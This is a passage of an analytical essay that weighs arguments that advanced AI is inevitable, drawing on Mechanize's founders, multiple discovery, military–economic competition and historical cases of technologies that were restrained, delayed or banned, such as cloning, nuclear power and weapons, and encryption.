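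In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) identified 19 leading AI executives and investors and found 32 essays, articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. From these he chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted excessive trust in technology, then counted the labels per thousand words, giving double weight to the more central ideas. A text's score is its total for expressing that trust minus its total for contradicting it.

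In ten of the 14 texts, he found a near-utopian future combined with technology as the driver of progress. The second label covers any sentence that presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so these ten essays by executives do not necessarily call AI inevitable. For example, the label would apply to a claim that electricity did more than anything else to raise living standards, even if the writer never called anything inevitable. The study gives no separate count for inevitability.

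It does show that these executives differ. Andreessen acknowledged no concerns about AI in his manifesto, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy scored strongly against trusting technology alone. Scores rose over time for five of the seven authors. But Pérez-Urbina warns that with only two texts each, a higher score may reflect a different audience or occasion. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are missing because neither had published a qualifying text.

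Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot, and their three texts can illustrate a pattern but not show how common it is. Pérez-Urbina's 14 texts are better evidence about a few prolific American executives than about the industry. The two studies only partly corroborate each other, because both include Andreessen's manifesto. Neither can show how such writing affects its readers. Pérez-Urbina leaves that question to surveys and experiments, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers.

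## The argument that discovery and competition make advanced AI inevitable

The start-up Mechanize aims to automate every job in the economy. Its founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) that somebody will do this whether or not they do. Their company seemed to face a choice between building agents that do entire jobs and building tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice, because the agents would be so much more useful that someone is bound to build them. In their view "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least roughly, by physics and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

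The argument has four premises:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, so people develop them in a more or less fixed order.
2. Inventors who have never heard of each other, and civilisations that have never met, arrive at the same technologies.
3. If a technology offers large and quick economic or military advantages, people will adopt it despite efforts to stop them.
4. Agents that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them.

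Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. This combines the arrival and form claims but not the pace claim, because they accept that barriers can delay a technology. Delay is therefore a third option, and they need a further argument to rule it out.

### What has to come first

Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the network of such dependencies the tech tree, and say that people discover it rather than design it.

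Some technologies do depend on others, but these dependencies determine only part of the order in which people develop them. Suppose technology A makes B possible and B makes C possible, while X leads to Y and Y to Z. If nothing connects the two chains, people could develop the six technologies in 20 different orders. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI for individual users, argues that there is no reason why tools for attacking computers have to come before tools for defending them: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Choosing to develop the protective technology first is known as differential technological development. Barnett and colleagues claim only that the order will be "roughly" the same whatever people do. That could be true over a thousand years even if a defense arrived ten years after the attack it protects against, but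 those ten years may matter to the people who live through them.

Barnett and colleagues also apply the tech tree to language models. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If that is right, developers build such models soon after the hardware allows it, and hardware is a good place to intervene because limiting the supply of chips could delay the advances that depend on them.

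Drago thinks the timing also depended on choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit. He believes decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, and other researchers might soon have found something similar to the transformer.

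### What multiple discovery shows

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the US patent office. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples. In 1961 he argued that they are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation.

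Merton's hypothesis is difficult to refute. When a scientist publishes a discovery, others working towards it usually stop, so a discovery with one discoverer may be one that others would also have made. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

Lists of famous pairs can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out everything else. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted more systematically. In a 1966 survey of scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Clancy estimates from this survey that the risk of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure they solve in a shared database, more than one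 team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02% among US patents.

These rates imply that for most ideas, nobody else is close to making the same discovery. If there is a 3% chance each year that someone else will make a given discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it in 20 years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10%, which lowers the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years to about 12%. Attention is very uneven, with the most popular group of proteins drawing almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that the broad course of human knowledge is robust but that its details could have turned out differently.

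Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* supports the claim about the trunk. Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and found that for 105 of them, more than one inventor had worked seriously on the idea or described a plausible way to do it. In 72 cases, more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He had to judge whether the inventors were independent, which is often unclear. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a way to vulcanise rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

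In a larger study based on citations, *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used an index that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. They selected 12,564 influential papers with high scores and treated papers as multiples if they had displaced the same predecessor. They found many such groups, a few of them very large, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

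This is indirect evidence, because two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas, or one can build on the other. The researchers say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

Both studies also have a selection problem. Potter started from a Wikipedia list of historic inventions, and Li and colleagues from papers that had already succeeded, so neither sample could include an invention that was possible but never made. Potter's results show that most great inventions didn't depend on one person, but not what share of possible inventions get made.

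For AI, the evidence still supports much of what Barnett and colleagues say about discovery. Companies and governments everywhere can see that better AI would be valuable, and thousands of researchers are looking for ways to build it. If one of them misses an idea, another will probably find it soon.

The claim that someone else would make a discovery anyway assumes that one researcher is removed while the rest carry on. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that the "inevitability" of a discovery holds only under conditions that nobody had properly identified, including how many competent people are working on the problem. If funders cut that number far enough, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was warning against cutting research that looks like wasteful duplication. By the same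 reasoning, slowing AI progress would require taking money and people away from the problem in many places at once.

An invention's arrival also doesn't determine its form or how people use it. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons produced different kinds of steam turbine within two years of each other. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe far more than China, partly because European printers needed a few dozen letters and Chinese printers needed thousands of characters. The fact that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone filings to the patent office on the same day in 1876 has no bearing on how quickly a country installed telephones or who owned the lines.

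### Civilisations that never met

Barnett and colleagues draw the same lesson from whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, monumental buildings, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately and work in much the same way.

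Proponents of the argument include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but didn't build carts, even though they built good roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. On either account, the same knowledge led to different results. The usual explanation implies that what a society adopts also depends on its surroundings, while Drago's answer implies that a society can leave a useful technology unused for centuries.

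The choice of societies to compare is another problem. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas points out that people tend to decide which societies count as civilisations by looking for stone monuments, roads and armies, so it is unsurprising that every civilisation has them. A historian who knows only the technologies that left durable remains will also see more convergence than there was. In the second century, for example, the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

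Some convergence is real despite these objections, since farming and writing arose independently in several places. But "farming" covers rice terraces and cattle ranches, and "writing" covers alphabets and pictures. If AI follows this pattern, we should expect many societies to end up with very capable machines of some kind. That prediction is far less specific than Mechanize's prediction of agents that replace workers.

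### Competition as a selection mechanism

Barnett and colleagues limit the third premise, about adoption, to technologies with overwhelming advantages. This lets them set aside nuclear power, which had cheap substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to bring benefits.

Drago thinks this makes their position unfalsifiable, because they can call a technology's advantage decisive if people adopt it and not decisive if they don't. He would be right if Barnett and colleagues judged advantages only afterwards. They could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be, then checking what happened to every technology that qualified. Their essay gives a few examples but doesn't include such a test.

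The political scientist Allan Dafoe had already made a stronger case for the premise in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. Critics of determinism often say that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2025 that he accepts this, but that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group uses a new technology to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

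In a hypothetical world of ten kingdoms, firearms become practical. Nine of the kings dislike them, but the tenth equips his army with them. Over the next century, some of his neighbours copy him and he conquers the rest. Every remaining kingdom now has firearms, although nearly every king would have preferred a world without them. Dafoe calls this process "military–economic adaptationism". It resembles natural selection in that it requires variation and competition, in this case among societies, but does not require anyone to intend the outcome.

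G. A. Cohen had a selection mechanism for workshops but not for whole societies. Dafoe's mechanism meets Elster's demand for a causal explanation. It also avoids part of Levine and Wright's objection about capacities, because a ruling class that blocks improvement can lose to a foreign army even if its own subjects are too weak to remove it. Brenner's peasants could safely go without improving their methods only until a stronger neighbour arrived.

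Dafoe's theory is also bleaker than Cohen's, in which productive power grows because it spares people toil. In Dafoe's theory, military and economic competition favors whatever helps competitors win, which may leave everyone worse off.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one factory over five years will see managers, workers and customers shaping a machine, as Noble did with machine tools, but a comparison of many states over several centuries will show competition eliminating most of the alternatives. The pressure to adopt technology may also vary with international politics. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they fear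 attack or coercion.

AI only partly fits this scheme. The competition is intense, which favours determinism. But only a few companies and two leading states are at the frontier, and the question is usually about the next ten or twenty years. With so few competitors and so little time, individual decisions can matter a great deal. Dafoe doesn't recommend giving up. He thinks people who want to shape AI need an accurate picture of the constraints, so that they put their effort where its effects will last.

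### Completion and momentum

Arguments of this kind often include the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

This conjecture is almost purely an arrival claim. It gives no date or order, and it concerns capabilities, which several different technologies might provide. Bostrom noted that it could be false, because some technology might be possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop it even if other research continued. He has also long argued for differential technological development, which would make no sense if the conjecture implied a fixed order of development. Someone can accept the conjecture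 and still think that humanity should take 200 years to develop superintelligence.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that society shapes a technological system most easily while the system is young. As the system grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and regulators who depend on it, and it becomes much harder to redirect. Hughes called this technological momentum. His examples included the German chemical industry, which had built plants and gained expertise for making ammonia at high pressure. After the First World War, its engineers looked for other uses for that knowledge and made methanol and synthetic petrol.

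Hughes argues that inevitability is a matter of degree and grows over time. This is a reason to doubt that the invention of the transistor fixed the future of AI. But it also means that changing course gets harder later, because every data centre, loan and specialised career adds to the momentum. Drago similarly thinks the time to invest in tools that assist workers is now, while ordinary people still earn wages and can pay for them.

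### Whether agents must beat tools

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, since the other three are equally compatible with a world full of powerful tools. Barnett and colleagues support it with the example of cleaning rooms. A company can give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, but somebody still has to be in each room. If it builds a robot that cleans a room alone, it can manufacture a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms without any human cleaners. They think this applies to virtually every job.

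The example shows why a company would want the robot once it works as well as a cleaner and costs less. Drago disputes whether that has to happen first, or everywhere. He points to solar power, which was once far too expensive to compete with coal but became competitive after governments subsidised it and manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more. Tools that assist workers could follow a similar path. There are many more individual workers than large employers, so their makers might get more feedback and improve the tools faster. He also hopes for very capable systems in narrow fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

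His case has weakened since he made it. Agents were unreliable then, and he cited a researcher who called them "slop", but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work. Still, the solar example shows that the winner of a competition can depend on what governments did before it began. The example would be less encouraging if agents were cheaper than any worker with any tool, because subsidies would have to continue forever.

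Even then, people don't buy on cost alone. Some will pay to hear a human musician, and a law can require a human judge. Barnett and colleagues could reply that such jobs will be a small part of the economy, and that a country that protects too many of them will fall behind. They may be right, but this makes the fourth premise depend on the third. They also move too quickly from probability to necessity when they write that replacement agents will "likely" be far more competitive, "making their creation inevitable". If each of their four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%.

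### Rivals who agree, and reasons to hurry

Barnett and colleagues argue that any nation that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. This argument, like the effective accelerationists' argument from competition, fails if every nation able to build AI holds back. Dafoe's mechanism has the same limit. If the ten kings had agreed to do without firearms and could have inspected one another's armouries, competition would not have selected for firearms.

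Such an agreement would have to last and include everyone capable of breaking it. If a single king cheated successfully, the others would be in the same position as before the agreement. Keeping the agreement gets harder over time as the technology becomes cheaper and more people can build it, so competition makes a permanent ban much harder to sustain than a ten-year delay. But how hard it is to reach and keep an agreement depends on politics and inspection, and can't be inferred from the tech tree or the history of the telephone.

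Even if full automation is certain to come, it doesn't follow that anyone should hasten it. Barnett and colleagues recognize this and end with a separate argument that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring great material wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives, so they want it sooner. Someone can accept everything they say about inevitability and still reject this premise, which is about values and risks.

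Whether sooner is better depends partly on what people could do with extra time. Suppose full automation would bring the same benefit every year for 1,000 years if it went well, and nothing if it went badly. Waiting a year loses one year's benefit. If people used that year to reduce the chance of a bad outcome by one percentage point, they would gain the equivalent of about ten years' benefit, and a reduction of a tenth of a point would be enough to break even. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would set the threshold higher, because some of those people will die waiting for cures that automation could bring. Knowing that full automation will arrive doesn't help with this calculation, which depends on safety and medicine.

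The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago considers the inevitability claim a recruiting tactic, and says that people who truly believed it wouldn't need to do anything. He is wrong on the second point, because people may want to hasten something they consider inevitable, as Marx did when he wrote of shortening the birth-pangs. But if Mechanize's engineers can bring full automation forward, its date depends partly on what people like them do. Engineers who decline to join may delay it a little, and governments could delay it more.

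Barnett's own forecast gives people a reason to want that delay. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He and his colleagues expect redistribution, investments and charity to support people who can no longer earn a living. A reader of Marx might well accept that automation is coming but insist that it is still undecided who will own the machines.

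## Technologies that were refused, delayed or adopted despite bans

The case for inevitability rests partly on the historical claim that nobody has managed to give up a technology that offered a large and quick advantage. Some people go further, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2023 that "the option of not building, saying no, perhaps even just slowing down" does not exist (quoted in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of protests against technologies).

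Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies", because most of the machines that people could build are useless. She also listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. One of her examples is a vaccine for strep A, a bacterial infection that was killing about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

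Many of these cases are delays, or refusals in some places only. The strep A trials eventually became legal again, American companies frack on a huge scale, and American farmers grow genetically modified crops on more than 70 million hectares. These cases are consistent with the arrival claim, but they contradict Suleyman's additional claim that slowing down was impossible.

Penicillin, another of Grace's examples, was delayed although nobody opposed it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. At the very least, a technology can be possible and extremely useful for a decade before anyone tries hard to develop it.

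### What counts as a resisted temptation

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has looked for better evidence. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project excludes cases in which a company dropped a product because it would lose money or because the company feared only for its own staff.

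AI Impacts has investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more, from airships to human genetic engineering, but AI Impacts calls these only "plausible" because it hasn't studied them.

Geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. But no company could charge the world for those benefits. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned any more. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), the researcher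 Rick Korzekwa calls this difficulty in capturing value the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so AI would be harder to resist than either.

Many cases may also have gone unrecorded. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that a weapon nobody built ends up as an obscure footnote, and that people later assume it could never have worked. On the other hand, the people who compile these lists are looking for restraint. The lists can therefore show that restraint happens, but not how often.

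### Cloning and editing human embryos

In February 1997, news broke of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* says that human reproductive cloning has seemed inevitable ever since. Scientists first cloned human embryos in 2013. Nearly seven years later, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) wrote in *Human reproductive cloning* that, as far as he knew, nobody had made a cloned baby, tried to make one or announced a plan to. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but Landymore (2026) explained in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* that he had only created stem cells.

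Laws are part of the reason human reproductive cloning hasn't happened. More than 50 countries had banned it, though the United States had not, according to a United Nations University report described in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Treaty talks had failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the UN's 2005 declaration isn't binding. Many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, as Greely notes, and it hasn't happened there either. Doctors who tried it would risk their careers and the child's health, and they would have very few customers.

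The restraint has also had few downsides. Scientists once hoped to get stem cells matched to a patient from cloned embryos, but they can now make such cells by reprogramming adult ones.

Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but reply that it pays off too slowly to test restraint, since only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They are right, and their case is even stronger if we count from the first cloned human embryos in 2013, because if a state had cloned its best physicists that year, the clones would now be only about twelve. So cloning shows that people can leave a feasible technology alone for years without a worldwide ban, but it is weak evidence about technologies that pay off quickly.

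Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, has a messier record. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical from about 2013, and by 2015 scientists were calling for a moratorium on using it to make babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so anyway, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew and didn't stop him. A survey described in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, though some are only guidelines. The main restraint is on births, since laboratories in many countries may still edit embryos for research.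 Most families lose little from this restraint, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead.

Biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s, when they first learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that they might create microbes that cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a worldwide halt to certain experiments, and universities and companies observed it. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the work could resume under safety rules. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small community that shared norms and broadly agreed on the risks. The pause was short and its organisers always meant to end it, so it is evidence about whether a technology can be slowed, but not about whether it can be prevented.

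### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States has finished only two reactors that it started building after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and both begun in 2013. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, attributes this to increasingly strict safety regulations, which sometimes changed during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. The restraint applied to new construction, and existing reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity.

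He estimates the harm from this by supposing that another fifth, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from new reactors instead of coal. Under better rules, nuclear power might be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, which would save $16 billion a year. Replacing coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths.

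Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power had cheap substitutes, and Heninger's figures for gas support them. Coal is a good substitute only for the company that burns it, because the company doesn't pay for the deaths coal causes. So Americans gave up something very valuable, but no company or rival state could have gained an overwhelming advantage by using nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power and has gained no such advantage over its neighbours. The reply therefore successfully defends Mechanize's premise, but it also implies that a rich country can forgo tens of billions of dollars a year for decades.

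The restraint on building reactors also reinforced itself for a time, because American reactor builders lost the chance to cut their costs by building more, as makers of solar panels did. After more than 40 years, it is weakening, partly because rich technology firms want electricity for AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists such firms among the main backers of a nuclear revival that would power data centres. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that efforts to speed up nuclear projects for AI raise serious safety concerns.

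### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test than nuclear power because the weapons have no substitute. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945. This is good evidence for the arrival claim.

But they also say that many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and the record supports this claim less well. President Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had it, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different state, only about a quarter to a third of those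 states acquired nuclear weapons.

Governments have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most states to do without them. Inspectors monitor nuclear sites, and suppliers control the trade in enriched uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can build a nuclear weapon. Some states also had a partial substitute, because the United States promised to defend them. But states that forgo nuclear weapons have to depend on other states' promises. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it, although Ukraine had never had full control of those weapons.

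Without inspections, a country can secretly break a ban, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

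The United States gave up little by complying, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to aim. The Soviet leaders thought they could cheat without being caught, and for years they were right. Mechanize's essay doesn't mention this case, though the case supports the essay's pessimism about treaties. However, the secret programme never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so it is weak evidence that competition forces states to adopt such weapons.

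### Encryption

Until the 1970s, strong encryption was almost entirely a government business. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency feared it would lose the ability to read foreign messages. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried to cut off research funding and warned conference organisers that they might be breaking arms-export rules. After a public row, it agreed with academics in 1979 on a limited review of their research.

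For about two decades, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. In the 1990s it promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decrypt messages with keys held in escrow. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and people were sharing the software over the internet. A 1996 report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government lifted most of the export controls within a few years.

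Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts "collapsed within five years", which is roughly true of the fight in the 1990s but leaves out the earlier controls. Vermeer thinks the policy very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined users could still get it. But it also caused American software companies to lose business to foreign ones, and the deliberately weak encryption in products made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

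Encryption is the best example of a failed ban in Mechanize's essay, because it was useful at once, had no good substitute and cost nothing to copy. The essay's two older examples are weaker because neither was an attempt to stop a technology. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery to keep the technology to itself, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press to control what people printed, and failed to hold back Protestantism.

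### How AI compares

The table sets AI beside these technologies on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Technology | Advantage to the adopter | Substitutes | Who could build it | How visible it is | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning and germline editing | Small, after decades | Stem cells, embryo testing | Specialist laboratories | Low before a birth | Human eggs, skilled staff |
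| Nuclear power | Moderate, over decades | Coal and gas | Many states | High | Large sums of capital |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, immediate | An ally's protection | Dozens of states | High for tests, lower for programmes | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Many states | Low | Few |
| Strong encryption | Large, immediate | Poor ones | Any good programmer | Low | None |
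| Frontier AI | Potentially very large, within months or years | Older models, human workers | A few companies in two countries | High for data centres, low for what they run | Advanced chips, electricity |

The size and speed of the advantage AI offers make restraint less likely. AI also earns money at every stage of its development, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is worth nothing until it is finished. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay notes that states have found it easier to drop projects that were long and uncertain and yielded no profitable products along the way. A reader's comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism* objects that policymakers never saw technologies such as genetically modified crops as uniquely important to competitiveness, and suggests that AI is more like the railways. The study's author replies that some Swedish politicians did see nuclear weapons as uniquely important to national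 security, but Sweden still gave up its programme.

Grace questions whether the most dangerous AI offers any advantage. She argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy its builders, it is as useless to them as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. That is a good reason not to build one, but it will restrain only developers who believe it, and many developers expect to keep control.

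The small number of actors and the scarcity of inputs are more encouraging. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Only the United States and China are in the race. He thinks it would have been much easier to argue that nuclear proliferation was inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb.

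Borretti exaggerates a little. Google also trains frontier models, and although he writes that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere", China and India are building many reactors. Still, a few companies and two governments are far fewer actors than arms controllers had to deal with in the 1960s, and the chips come from very few factories. But his argument is about whether people could stop AI, not whether they will, and two governments that both want to race can be harder to restrain than thirty undecided ones.

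Concentration may not last. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (Barnett, who did not write the Mechanize essay, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to use that ability.) Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and he cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training its equal in the same time would take about 400 chips after five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find 30, which would fit in a cupboard.

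Anyone can download an open model. The largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a model that needed a vast data centre to train can run on a few chips. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. In this respect, AI resembles nuclear weapons until a model is trained and released, and encryption afterwards.

Governments can act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. But *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the company said rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials.

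More efficient algorithms limit how long Borretti's argument will hold, but they don't refute it. They help others reach a given level of ability, but advancing the frontier still takes enormous numbers of chips. Much of the progress in algorithms probably comes from the few companies at the frontier, so slowing them down would also slow that progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes restrictions on research as well as on chips, though the research restrictions would be much harder to enforce.

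### Arrival and pace

None of these cases is a clear counterexample to Mechanize's narrow premise. The technologies that people have refused almost everywhere offered small, slow or uncertain gains, while the two that offered large and immediate gains, nuclear weapons and strong encryption, both arrived. But two cases are weak evidence for a general law of history. They also don't show that any particular AI system will arrive, because nobody yet knows how large an advantage superintelligence would give its owner, or whether it would have an owner.

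The cases count much more heavily against the pace claim. Governments kept nuclear weapons out of most countries for generations, and American regulation nearly stopped reactor construction. Even the failed controls on encryption probably slowed its spread. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible, but treat it as a minor concession. Grace thinks this is a common mistake, in which people reason that if they can't stall AI forever, they can't stall it at all.

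Slowing the spread of AI may not be enough, though. With most of these technologies, the risk grows with the number of people who have them, so a ban that a few states evade still does a lot of good. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an agreement as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has left nine states with nuclear weapons, would fail.

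## How expecting a race can cause one

Governments could sign an agreement to slow AI down and then break it, so each has to guess what the others would do. This can lead to race dynamics, in which competitors speed up, and may cut safety work, because each expects the others to press ahead. An inevitability narrative can start such a race by making each competitor expect that the others won't slow down.

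### Predictions that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton, who also studied multiple discovery, named this kind of belief in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as a false view of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails, and the people who believed the rumour take the failure as proof that they were right. In another example, which is closer to AI, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles of arms help to bring the war about.

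*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, by the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), sets stricter tests. A belief counts as self-fulfilling only if it causes behaviour that causes the outcome, and if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also mistakenly think they had merely recognised the truth. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

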